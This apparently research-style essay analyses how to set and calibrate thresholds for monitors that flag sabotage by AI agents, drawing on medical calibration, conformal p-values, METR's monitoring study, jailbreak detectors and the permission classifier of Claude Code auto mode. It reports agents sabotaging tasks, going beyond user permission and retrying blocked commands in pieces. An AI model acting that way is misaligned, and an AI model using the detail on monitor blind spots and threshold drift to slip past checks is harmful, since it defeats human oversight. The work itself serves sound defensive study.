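Medical statisticians have measured how much usefulness a model can lose through poor calibration alone. The textbook chapter *Risk Predictions* gives a fictional example. Two laboratories sort 300 cancer patients into the same three groups of 100, so both have an AUROC of 0.65. The first estimates recurrence risks of 50%, 35% and 20% for the groups, and the second estimates 25%, 10% and 5%. The actual rates are 33%, 17% and 11%. If chemotherapy were worthwhile above a risk of 15%, a doctor should treat 200 patients, but would treat all 300 if they trusted the first laboratory and only 100 if they trusted the second.

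Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, calculated the damage for four simulated models of a disease that affects 20% of patients. One model was well calibrated. They made the other three by adding a constant to the first model's log-odds, so that these models overestimated, underestimated or severely underestimated every patient's risk. This didn't change the order of the patients, so all four models had an AUROC of 0.75.

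They compared the models by net benefit, which is the share of all patients who are ill and get treated, minus a weight times the share who are healthy and get treated. At a treatment threshold t, the weight is t/(1 − t), which equals c/L in the cost rule. For example, a threshold of 5% implies that missing a case is 19 times as bad as treating a healthy patient.

| Policy | Net benefit at a 5% threshold | At 10% | At 20% |
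|---|---|---|---|
| Well-calibrated model | 0.160 | 0.124 | 0.072 |
| Overestimating model | 0.158 | 0.116 | 0.042 |
| Underestimating model | 0.148 | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Severely underestimating model | 0.092 | 0.037 | 0.008 |
| Treat everyone | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.000 |

At the 5% threshold, both underestimating models did worse than treating everyone, which requires no model. The worst model's net benefit was 0.067 lower than the calibrated model's, equivalent to treating 67 fewer ill patients per 1,000 with no reduction in unnecessary treatments. Its log-odds are too low by 2, so a patient with a stated risk of 5% has a true risk of about 28%. A doctor who applies the 5% threshold to this model therefore treats no one whose true risk is between 5% and 28%.

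The doctor could undo all of this by moving the threshold to a stated risk of 0.7%, which selects the same patients as the calibrated model does at 5%. But the doctor would first have to know that 0.7% is the right threshold.

The simulation also included a test with only a yes-or-no result. It caught 95% of ill patients and wrongly flagged half of the healthy ones, for an AUROC of 0.725. Its net benefit was higher than the calibrated model's at all three thresholds, such as 0.169 against 0.160 at 5%. So yes-or-no flags from one monitor can be more useful than calibrated probabilities from another, if the flags better separate sabotage from other runs for the decision at hand.

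Sabotage is presumably much rarer than a disease with a prevalence of 20%, and a real monitor's errors are unlikely to be one constant shift, so it is unclear whether these losses would be as large for sabotage. It is easier to predict which kind of error would do more harm. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) explains that underestimation tends to do the most harm when the threshold is below the base rate, and overestimation when it is above. If one run in 10,000 is sabotage, the 6.6% boundary for pausing an agent is far above the base rate, so overestimation would be the greater danger. If the monitor gave 10% to a run whose true probability was 1%, the operator would pause the agent at an expected cost of $10,500, when reading the transcript would have cost $2,100.

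### Is measured precision enough?

An operator might not need a probability for each run. It could be enough to flag runs above some threshold, read a random sample of the flagged runs and count how many are sabotage. If the monitor flags n runs with precision r, acting on the flags prevents losses of nrL and costs n(1 − r)c in false alarms. Acting on them is therefore worthwhile when r > c/(c + L), the same cutoff as for a single run. Hoessly proves the equivalent result for medical models, where treating the flagged patients beats treating nobody exactly when precision exceeds the threshold probability.

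The objection is right for a single yes-or-no decision where the stakes are similar across runs. In the million-run example, a random sample of 500 flagged runs would contain about four cases of sabotage. It could easily contain two or seven by chance, but any of these results would put precision far above 1 in 10,000. The operator can therefore decide to keep reading flagged runs without knowing what probability of sabotage a score of 80 represents.

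A threshold can have precision above the cut and still not be the best one. Suppose the loss in the 1,000-run example is $2,000, so the cut is 4.8%. Flagging the top 100 runs gives a precision of 8%, which is above the cut, and a gain of $6,800 after the cost of false alarms. Flagging only the top 20 would gain $10,600, because the other 80 runs have a precision of 2.5% and lose money. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, make the same point about medical models, which can do better than both treating everyone and treating nobody and still gain substantially from recalibration. To find the best threshold, the operator has to measure precision among the runs just above it, which is a calibrated probability for a narrow band of scores.

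Precision also doesn't measure how much the monitor misses. Hoessly's second condition is that flagging beats treating every case as positive only if the event rate among the *unflagged* cases is below the cut. In the million-run example, that rate is about 1 in 49,500, which is below the cut. But to find one missed case by random sampling, reviewers would have to read almost 50,000 transcripts on average, at a cost of nearly $5 million. Combining precision with the detection rate in a single score doesn't solve the problem either. In *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, Assel and Vickers (2025) applied the usual combination, the F1 score, to a cancer scenario in which a missed case can be fatal and a biopsy is merely unpleasant. A test with fewer false alarms scored higher than the one that missed the fewest cancers.

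Where stakes differ, the operator can measure precision separately for payment software, documentation and so on. This works when there are only a few categories. With twenty categories and 500 transcripts in each, reviewers would have to read 10,000 transcripts, nearly every flagged run in the example. A model that estimates each run's probability could pool evidence across categories, but it would need confirmed cases of sabotage to train on, and there may be very few.

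An average across flagged runs is also a poor basis for accusing a particular agent. In a group of flagged runs with a precision of 80%, half the runs might have a 99% chance of being sabotage and the other half a 61% chance. Under the hypothetical costs above, the operator should withdraw the agents responsible for the first half and only pause those responsible for the second.

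## How is a threshold set from benign runs, and how exact is it?

An operator usually has many ordinary runs and little or no confirmed sabotage. The ordinary runs are enough to set a threshold with a chosen false-positive rate, but with only a hundred or so runs, the true rate may differ a lot from the chosen one.

### Cutting at a quantile

The operator first fixes everything that affects the score, including the monitor, its prompt and the way step scores combine into a run score. The operator then scores a baseline set of n benign runs that played no part in building the monitor, and sorts the scores from highest to lowest. If the allowed false-positive rate is α, the threshold is the k-th highest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. The monitor flags every later run that scores strictly above the threshold. With 999 benign runs and an allowed rate of 1%, k is 10.

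This works because a new benign run from the same setting is equally likely to land in any of n + 1 places in the sorted list, from above the highest score to below the lowest. Exactly k of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is k/(n + 1), which is at most α. This holds whatever the scale of the scores or the shape of their distribution, so it applies to both stated ratings and probe outputs. However, changing the monitor's prompt or model invalidates the threshold. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), a study of email filters, recommends rescoring fresh legitimate examples after any such change.

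The operator can set the threshold from benign runs alone, but the detection rate is then unknown. For example, a monitor that assigned scores at random would meet a 1% limit on false positives but catch only 1% of sabotage.

A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss most or all sabotage at a given threshold. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a probe that predicted whether an agent would carry out a malicious instruction planted in the data it read. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but with the threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction. Operators need examples of sabotage to measure the detection rate, and in practice they probably have to stage some.

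### How far off can the threshold be?

The rate k/(n + 1) is an average over all the baseline sets an operator might have collected. An operator has only one set, and the highest scores in it may be unusually high or low by chance.

The size of this error follows from a short calculation. Take any share x, such as 5%, and consider the benign runs that make up the top x of all benign scores. The true false-positive rate is at most x when the threshold falls in that top group, and this happens when at least k of the n baseline runs came from it. If the runs are independent and no scores are tied, then

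P(true rate ≤ x) = P(at least k successes in n trials, each with probability x).

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) uses this binomial argument for prediction methods in general. The resulting distribution of the true rate is Beta(k, n − k + 1).

With 120 benign runs and an allowed false-alarm rate of 5%, k is 6. The true rate averages 5.0%, but its 95% range runs from about 2% to 9%, and there is a 44% chance that it is above 5%. An operator who planned for 50 false alarms in every 1,000 benign runs could get anywhere from about 20 to 90.

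METR's monitoring study of January 2026 had baseline sets of about this size. For each pair of agent and monitor, METR set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of the runs in which the agent did only its assigned task, rather than relying on the monitor's stated probabilities being accurate. For one pair the threshold was 0.12, so the monitor flagged runs it had rated 87% likely to be innocent.

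METR chose a 5% false-positive rate because a lower rate would have required many more benign runs. Even at 5%, it noted, only about six of 120 benign runs determine the threshold. Its main measure was the share of runs in which an agent completed a second, unassigned task without the monitor flagging it. METR estimated the uncertainty in this share by resampling the runs. With the threshold held fixed, the 95% intervals were at most about 10 percentage points wide. When METR recalculated the threshold for every resample, some intervals grew to about 50 points, so most of the uncertainty in those cases came from the position of the threshold.

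As a rule of thumb, the relative error of the false-positive rate is about 1/√k, where k is the number of benign runs above the threshold. The error is about 40% for k = 6 and 10% for k = 100. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives this rule in a slightly different form. For a given number of benign runs, k shrinks with the allowed rate, so the relative error grows. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 examples for most purposes. If the allowed rate is 10%, this should keep the true rate between about 8% and 12%. If the allowed rate is 1%, the range is 0.5% to 1.7%, so the operator can't tell whether to expect 5 or 17 false alarms per thousand runs. Getting the relative error down to 10% at an allowed rate of 0.1% would take about 100,000 benign runs.

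### Promising a rate with 95% confidence

Some operators need more than an average. They might want to tell a customer, with 95% confidence, that the false-positive rate is no higher than α. The strictest threshold available from the baseline set is its highest score, so k = 1. The true rate exceeds α only if none of the n baseline runs came from the top α of benign scores, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. Setting this to at most 5% gives

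n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α).

For α = 1%, the right-hand side is 298.1, so the operator needs 299 runs. The table also gives the much smaller number needed to keep the average rate at or below α.

| False-positive rate | Benign runs needed on average | Benign runs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

If an operator collects only 99 benign runs and sets the threshold at the highest score, there is a 37% chance that the true false-positive rate is above 1%. By the formula, the operator needs about 37,400 benign runs for the 0.008% rate in the earlier example, where half the flags would be real if one run in 10,000 were sabotage.

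*Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, 2026) also reports the figures in the last column, and applies the method to photographs of manufactured parts. Each baseline set had 150 photographs of flawless parts. With that many, even a threshold at the highest score gives only 78% confidence in a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, and the lowest limit that can be supported at 95% confidence is just under 2%.

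This confidence requires a higher threshold, so the monitor will miss some sabotage that a lower one would have caught. With 299 runs and the threshold at the highest score, the true rate will average 0.33%, a third of the 1% the operator was willing to accept. More benign runs allow a lower threshold. With 473 runs the operator can set it at the second-highest score and still promise a rate of at most 1%, and with 913 at the fifth-highest, where the true rate averages 0.55%. To promise at most 5% from 120 runs, an operator would have to use the second-highest score instead of the sixth. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015) makes the same kind of correction, replacing the ordinary quantile with a stricter ranked score.

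In Deng's tests, the target was a false-positive rate of at most 10%. The method put the threshold at the ninth-highest of 150 scores, which in theory gives an average rate of 6.0%. On new photographs from three imaging methods, the average rates for nine combinations of detector and imaging method were between 4.8% and 6.8%. On a separate set of photographs of magnetic tiles, five of the six thresholds had rates between 4.8% and 9.2%, and the sixth had 12.3%. One miss in six is not alarming, since each threshold had about a 3% chance of a rate above 10%.

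The detection rate was much less steady. In the case Deng singles out, the AUROC varied by only about 0.006 across three random splits of the data, while the share of defects detected ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%. The splits changed the detector's reference images as well as the baseline set, so the threshold may not account for all of the variation in the detection rate.

The same calculation can show when a threshold misses its target rate by more than chance would plausibly explain. Gao set a threshold for a 10% false positive rate at the fifth-highest of 100 benign scores, and it then flagged 14 of 75 new benign cases, or 18.7%. A result that high would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time, which suggests that the two sets of cases came from different distributions.

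### The benign percentile as a p-value

Instead of a yes-or-no flag, the operator can report how each run compares with the baseline set. For a run with score s, the conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of baseline runs scoring s or higher) / (n + 1).

A new run's conformal p-value is (k + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of benign baseline runs and k is how many of them score at least as high as the new run. If nine of 999 baseline runs do, the p-value is 10/1,000, or 1%. The p-value is roughly 100% minus the run's percentile among benign runs, so the 99th percentile corresponds to a p-value of about 1%. The added 1 counts the new run itself. It ensures that a benign run has at most a 1% chance of a p-value of 1% or lower, averaged over possible baseline sets. It also means that no p-value can be lower than 1/(n + 1), which is about 0.8% with 120 baseline runs, however blatant the sabotage.

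A run's p-value is the probability that a benign run would score at least as high. It doesn't account for how often runs are benign, so a p-value of 1% doesn't mean a 99% probability of sabotage. In 10,000 runs with no sabotage, about 100 will have p-values of 1% or lower, and the probability that any of them is sabotage is zero.

The same p-value cutoff can give very different precision, the share of flags that are correct, depending on how common malicious or unwanted messages are. Bista and colleagues tested an email filter that flagged emails with p-values of 1% or lower, based on scores from a small language model trained to recognise such messages. It caught 99.5% of them and flagged 0.6% of legitimate emails. Precision was 99.4% in their test set, where half the emails were malicious or unwanted, and fell to 78% when they reduced that share to 2%. It would be 1.6% if the share were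 one in 10,000.

Bista and colleagues use their p-value to choose a response, though they state that it is not a probability of phishing. An email with a p-value above 10% goes through, lower values bring in an analyst and then a specialist, and a value of 0.5% or lower triggers a reversible automatic block. On average, the filter therefore blocks at most 0.5% of legitimate emails. To decide whether blocking is worthwhile, an operator would need to know what share of blocked emails are legitimate, and the threshold doesn't limit that share.

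Under some conditions, p-values can be used to limit the share of flags that are false. Suppose an operator has 1,000 new runs and wants benign runs to make up at most 10% of the flags on average. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most i × 10%/1,000, and flags the first i runs. Bates and colleagues prove that this works with conformal p-values, on average over baseline sets. The operator doesn't need to know the base rate, but does need a very large baseline set when sabotage is rare. To flag a single run out of 1,000, its p-value must be 0.01% or lower, which requires at least 9,999 baseline runs. With only 999, the lowest possible p-value is 0.1%, so the procedure flags either at least ten runs or none.

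An unlucky baseline set also distorts every p-value in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel out over many runs. Bates and colleagues examined Fisher's test, which combines many p-values to judge whether a whole batch contains anything unusual. The test should raise a false alarm 5% of the time, but it does so 20.5% of the time when the batch is three times as large as the baseline set and both are large. They also derived stricter p-values that hold at every threshold at once for a chosen share of baseline sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 baseline runs, this correction raises an ordinary p-value of 2.5% to about 3.8%.

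### Tied scores

Language models tend to give round-number scores, so many runs tie. Suppose that of 120 benign runs, three score 95, nine score 90 and the rest score lower. A 5% limit allows six flags, but the sixth-highest score is 90, and the tie there makes exactly six impossible. An operator who flags only runs above 90 gets three flags (2.5%), while one who also flags runs at 90 gets twelve (10%), twice the limit. Deng proves that the 95% guarantee holds even with ties, as long as only runs strictly above the threshold are flagged.

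Software can easily mishandle scores tied at the threshold. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which predicts when an agent is about to fail at its task, set its threshold slightly above a group of tied scores. Its first version compared numbers at too low a precision to register the difference, so tied runs counted as alarms and the false-alarm rate rose. After the correction, 25 of 48 experiments produced no alarms, because too many successful runs had reached the highest possible score for any threshold to be usable.

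Bista and colleagues found similar problems when they asked general-purpose models for the probability that an email was phishing. Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 different values across tens of thousands of emails, and GPT-4o gave 10.

| Allowed false-positive rate | Claude: actual rate | Claude: detection rate | GPT-4o: actual rate | GPT-4o: detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.2% | 72.9% | 0.1% | 56.4% |
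| 1% | 0.8% | 87.5% | 0.1% | 56.4% |
| 5% | 0.8% | 87.5% | 1.5% | 88.7% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 97.0% | 6.7% | 95.3% |

Raising Claude's limit on false positives from 1% to 5% changed nothing, because no usable threshold gave a rate between the two. With a 1% limit, GPT-4o flagged only 0.1% of legitimate emails and missed almost half of the malicious or unwanted ones.

One remedy is to break ties at random, which raised GPT-4o's detection rate at the 1% limit to 80%. But 17% of all decisions then depended on a random draw, so the same email could pass on one attempt and fail on the next. That would be hard to defend to someone whose work the monitor had flagged. A better remedy is to get finer scores. Bista and colleagues let GPT-4o's answers vary and averaged the scores from three answers per email. Compared with using a single varying answer, averaging increased the number of distinct scores from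 33 to 105 and the detection rate from 28.5% to 73.2%, while the false-positive rate stayed at about 0.5%. It also triples the cost. Token probabilities, where the model's provider makes them available, can break ties without extra answers.

### Runs that resemble each other

The formulas assume that the runs are independent. An agent that attempts the same task twenty times will probably produce similar transcripts with similar scores, which carry less information than transcripts from twenty different tasks.

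METR's benign runs came from at most six tasks. In an extreme case, all runs of the same task would get nearly the same score, and 120 runs from six tasks would amount to six observations. A threshold set at the sixth-highest score would then come from the most suspicious-looking task, and a seventh task would have a one-in-seven chance of scoring above it, or 14% rather than 5%. This matters less for METR, which compared runs on the same few tasks, than for an operator applying the threshold to new tasks. METR's resampling also treated runs as independent and didn't keep the number from each task constant, so even its wide intervals may understate the uncertainty about other tasks.

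Gao groups runs built from the same request template and uses only the highest benign score from each group. In a test with web-browsing agents, this left 23 independent benign groups. Gao's procedure needs 29 to support a limit of even 10% on the false-positive rate, so it set no threshold and the monitor flagged nothing. Gao warns against reporting the resulting false-positive rate of zero as a success.

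A related mistake is to set the threshold on steps and then apply it to whole runs. Hollinsworth and colleagues set theirs at the 99th percentile of innocent steps, which suits a step-by-step comparison of monitors. But an operator who flagged a run whenever any of its 50 steps crossed such a threshold would have a false-positive rate per run of 39%, assuming the steps were independent. The rate could be anywhere from 1% to 50%, depending on how strongly the steps' scores are related. The operator can avoid this problem by setting the threshold on the highest step score from each baseline run.

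### Sabotage hidden in the baseline set

A baseline set of runs from real work may contain sabotage that nobody noticed. If the monitor gives those runs high scores, they raise the threshold. Suppose the operator sets the threshold at the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores, and five of the top ten runs are sabotage. The true false-positive rate is then about 0.5% instead of 1%, and the monitor misses sabotage that it would otherwise have caught.

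If the hidden sabotage gets low scores, the false-positive rate rises only slightly. For example, if 50 of the 1,000 runs are low-scoring sabotage, the top ten all come from the 950 benign runs. The false-positive rate is then about 1.05% instead of 1%, so the main risk from contamination is missed sabotage.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, used six image datasets to measure how outliers in the baseline set affect a threshold with an allowed false-alarm rate of 1%. They compared leaving the baseline set unchanged, deleting as many of the highest scores as there were outliers, and having someone check the 50 highest scores and remove only the real outliers.

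| Outliers in the baseline set | Actual rate, left alone | Actual rate, top scores deleted | Actual rate, top 50 checked | Increase in detection from checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 17% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 52% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 79% |

Deleting the top scores from the baseline set makes the threshold too low, because some of those scores belong to unusual but innocent examples. Building the baseline set only from runs that the monitor had already cleared causes the same problem. Checking 50 random examples and keeping the clean ones didn't work either. The lowest possible p-value with 50 examples is about 2%, so no run can be flagged at a 1% limit.

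These outliers were pictures of other kinds of objects, which a detector can usually tell apart. Sabotage subtle enough to escape the monitor may also escape a reviewer who checks the top 50 runs.

If only one run in 10,000 is sabotage, a baseline set of 299 runs has about a 3% chance of containing any. But when the threshold is the highest score in the set, a single sabotage run with that score determines it, so the operator should at least read the few runs closest to the threshold. Runs from artificial tasks, where the agent has no apparent reason to misbehave, are less likely to include sabotage, but they may look quite different from the agent's real work.

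## What happens to the false-positive rate when real work differs from the baseline?

A threshold set on benign runs controls the false-positive rate only for work that resembles those runs. An operator might build the baseline set from short test tasks and then apply the threshold to day-long jobs on live systems, where harmless runs contain more deletions, password requests and failed commands. The false-positive rate can then be several times what the operator chose, even if the baseline set is large enough to make sampling error negligible.

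### A small rise in benign scores

Suppose benign scores follow a normal curve. The threshold that 1% of benign runs exceed in the baseline is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If real work looks slightly more suspicious and every benign score rises by half a standard deviation, the threshold is 1.83 standard deviations above the new mean, and 3.4% of benign runs exceed it. If the scores rise by a full standard deviation, 9.2% do.

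More varied work also raises the false-positive rate, even when the average score stays the same. If the standard deviation of benign scores grows by half, a threshold that was 2.33 standard deviations above the mean is now 2.33 / 1.5 = 1.55 above it, and 6.0% of benign runs exceed it.

| Intended false-positive rate | Scores half a standard deviation higher | Scores one standard deviation higher | Spread larger by half |
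|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.6% | 26.0% | 13.6% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 9.2% | 6.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 2.0% |

The false-positive rate rises most, proportionally, at the strictest thresholds. The wider spread multiplies a 5% false-positive rate by less than three, but a 0.1% rate by about twenty. Operators looking for rare sabotage need strict thresholds to get reasonable precision, so the shift affects them most. Real scores may not follow a normal curve. Where many runs share a round-number score, a rise of a few points can push all of them over the threshold at once.

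The shift may affect only part of the work. Suppose one run in ten comes from a new type of task whose benign scores are one standard deviation higher. The false-positive rate is then 9.2% on the new tasks and still 1% on the rest, which makes the overall rate 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 9.2% = 1.8%. About half of all false alarms come from the new tasks, and the people who rely on those tasks face a rate about five times the overall one.

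A fall in scores is harder to notice because the operator sees fewer false alarms and has little reason to suspect a problem. Suppose sabotage runs score three standard deviations above benign runs on average, with the same spread, so the 1% threshold catches 75% of them. If real work is more routine than the baseline and all scores drop by half a standard deviation, the false-positive rate falls to 0.2% and the detection rate falls to 57%.

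### More sabotage, different work or different sabotage

If the curves stay the same and one run in 1,000 is sabotage, the AUROC is 0.98 and 7% of flagged runs are sabotage. Each row of the table changes only one thing.

| What changes | Order | False-positive rate | Calibrated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage becomes ten times as common | Survives: AUROC stays at 0.98 | Survives: stays at 1% | Fails: 43% of flagged runs are sabotage, not 7% |
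| Benign runs score half a standard deviation higher | Weakens: AUROC falls to 0.96 | Fails: rises to 3.4% | Fails: 2% of flagged runs are sabotage |
| Sabotage runs score one standard deviation lower | Weakens: AUROC falls to 0.92 | Survives: stays at 1% | Fails: 4% of flagged runs are sabotage |

The monitor still gives any particular transcript the same score, so it ranks two given runs as before. The "order" column shows how reliably that ranking puts sabotage above benign work. That reliability can also improve, for instance if the new benign work looks more innocent than the old.

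The false-positive rate depends only on benign runs, so changes in the sabotage don't affect it. This is an advantage over a calibrated probability, which fails in all three rows. But in the last row, the detection rate drops from 75% to 37% while every benign score stays the same, so even an up-to-date baseline of benign runs would not reveal the drop.

van Amsterdam (2025), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, proves a general version of the first row for medical models. Discrimination depends on how the evidence is distributed among the ill and among the healthy. Calibration depends on how many people with given evidence are ill. When an illness causes the evidence, as a heart attack causes chest pain, a clinic with more ill patients sees the same symptoms within each group. The detection rate, false-positive rate and AUROC therefore stay the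 same, but the stated probabilities become wrong.

His simulation includes a diagnostic test for a disease that affects 20% of people in screening and 50% in hospital, so the odds of illness are four times as high in hospital. A model fitted to the screening patients would therefore give a 20% risk to hospital patients whose true risk is 50%, although its AUROC would be the same in both places.

The result reverses when the evidence causes the outcome. Age and cholesterol help cause heart attacks, so a model that predicts future heart attacks from them can stay calibrated in a clinic with older patients, while its AUROC changes. The equivalent for AI agents would be to predict sabotage before the agent starts, using only facts about the task, such as whether it gives the agent access to a payment system. A monitor that reads an agent's actions works more like a diagnosis, because the decision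 to sabotage leads to the suspicious commands. Most monitors read both the task and the actions, so they fit neither case exactly. Van Amsterdam suggests using only one kind of evidence where possible, but a monitor can rarely judge an action without knowing what the user asked for.

He also tested the theory on a registry of heart disease models. Between studies, AUROC varied about eight times as much for models that predict future illness as for those that diagnose present illness, as the theory implies. The evidence is thin because only 16 of the 1,170 studies tested diagnostic models and none of the data covered calibration.

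When the prevalence of a disease changes, other things often change with it. In medicine, this is called the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found that a test's accuracy varied with prevalence. In pooled results, the false-positive rate rose by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each extra percentage point of prevalence. Accuracy also depends on the type of patient. A positive exercise test for heart disease had a likelihood ratio of 17.0 in people with lower blood pressure and 3.8 in people with high blood pressure.

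The same could happen with agents. If sabotage becomes more common because a company has switched to a new model, the new model's benign transcripts will probably look different too, and the false-positive rate will change along with the base rate.

van Amsterdam draws a useful lesson for testing. If both the AUROC and the calibration stay the same in a new environment, the environment probably wasn't very different from the old one. An operator who finds this when testing a monitor on two collections of runs has therefore learned little about how it will cope with a real change.

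### From curated prompts to real ones

The clearest measurements of such a shift come from a related task, screening prompts sent to chatbots. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to produce harmful output it would normally refuse to give. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that look for jailbreaks in a model's internal computations, as well as windowed perplexity, which measures how improbable a prompt's text is.

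They set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied it to harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of messages from real users. The table shows the share of the ToxicChat prompts that each detector flagged with each of four language models.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
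| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

MTK compares the model's internal representation of a prompt with its representations of known harmless and malicious prompts. Its false-positive rate was 2.3 to 5.4 times the intended 5%. If benign scores are normally distributed, that corresponds to a rise in those scores of about 0.5 to 1 standard deviation.

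A threshold set on only 200 prompts can miss its target by chance, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance should rarely produce a rate above about 9%. Sixteen of the twenty rates in the table are higher. They also set MTK's threshold on equally small samples from ToxicChat, which gave a lower false-positive rate on ToxicChat than the Dolly threshold did. The kind of prompt, rather than the number of prompts, therefore caused the gap.

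This happened partly because Dolly had also supplied harmless examples for building MTK and the linear probe. The researchers didn't use any prompt for both building and setting the threshold, but the new Dolly prompts still resembled the old ones and got low scores, which lowered the threshold. An operator could make the same mistake by using half of one collection of test runs to develop the monitor and the other half as the baseline set. The two halves share no runs, but both may differ from real work in the same way.

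The thresholds did no better on a second collection of real messages, WildChat, where 19 of the 20 false-positive rates were above 5%. Removing messages with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference. Thresholds set on one collection of real messages did not work perfectly on the other, but they worked better than thresholds set on Dolly.

Setting the threshold on ToxicChat brought MTK's false-positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but its average detection rate across twelve jailbreak families fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. Much of the earlier detection rate had come from a threshold that flagged far more harmless messages than intended.

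Results for some jailbreak families were even worse than the averages. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for one family but detected only 0.2% of it, because these jailbreaks typically scored higher than most harmless prompts but still below the threshold. On Llama-2, the same family's scores were clustered near the threshold, so raising the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% raised the detection rate from 11.4% to 100%. For a family like this, a slight shift in benign scores could determine whether a detector set to a fixed false-positive rate catches all of it or almost none.

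The detectors did worse at stricter thresholds. At an intended false-positive rate of 1%, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 41.6% of jailbreaks on average with any of the models, although the average AUROC was as high as 0.962.

Updating a detector to catch one kind of attack can weaken it against others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced a third of the malicious examples from one of MTK's sources with examples resembling an attack family the detector had missed, and then reset the threshold. On Llama-3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection fell for the target family as well as for the others, whose average dropped from 47.2% to 9.5%.

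These results come from prompt screening, where a detector reads one message. That is a much simpler task than checking hours of an agent's work for signs of sabotage, and the language models were small. The rates in the table therefore can't predict how much an agent monitor's false-positive rate would change. But they show that a threshold set on tidy examples can miss its target rate by a wide margin, which is a risk for any monitor whose operator sets the threshold on artificial tasks.

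### One classifier, many error rates

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, may take an action without asking the user. A fast first stage makes a yes-or-no decision, and a slower second stage reasons about any action the first stage flags. The classifier produces a verdict rather than a score, but its false-positive rate can still change as the work changes.

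Among 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the benign ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, for example by deleting more than it should have. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) got very different results in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests that left room for interpretation, such as asking the agent to clean up old jobs on a computer cluster where other people's jobs had similar names. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Auto mode let through 81% of those that went beyond the user's permission and blocked 20% of those that didn't.

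Ji and colleagues say the 17% and 81% figures can both be right, and they give two main reasons for the gap. Their tasks deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, which ordinary work rarely does. Also, 93 of the 253 actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode allows file edits inside the project folder without checking them. Anthropic chose this to save time, reasoning that people can review such edits later. But some of the files in these tasks controlled jobs and stored data, so 51 of the 93 edits went beyond the user's permission, and all 51 counted as misses. The other 42 were harmless and counted as correctly allowed. Leaving out the 93 edits lowers the miss rate to 70% and raises the false-positive rate to 32%.

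The samples of bad actions also differ. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they leave out actions nobody noticed. Ji and colleagues had a language model compare every action with a fixed list of permitted targets, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50 sampled actions. They may have somewhat overcounted false alarms, because the agent sometimes retried a blocked command in pieces, and each piece the classifier blocked counted again.

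The false-positive rate also varied within the study, although the agent and classifier stayed the same. Half the requests concerned low-impact systems, such as a development queue, and had a false-positive rate of 9%. The other half concerned high-impact systems, such as a production queue, and had a rate of 35%. An operator who had measured the rate only on development work would have expected about a quarter of the false alarms that production work produced.

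Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported newer results. In one experiment, 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session in which one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

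| Actions tested | Missed | Benign actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, after the changes | 7% | not given |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | not given |
| 52 real cases of overstepping, 10,000 ordinary actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Ambiguous requests, only the 160 actions the classifier checked | 70% | 32% |
| Ambiguous requests, all 253 actions | 81% | 20% |

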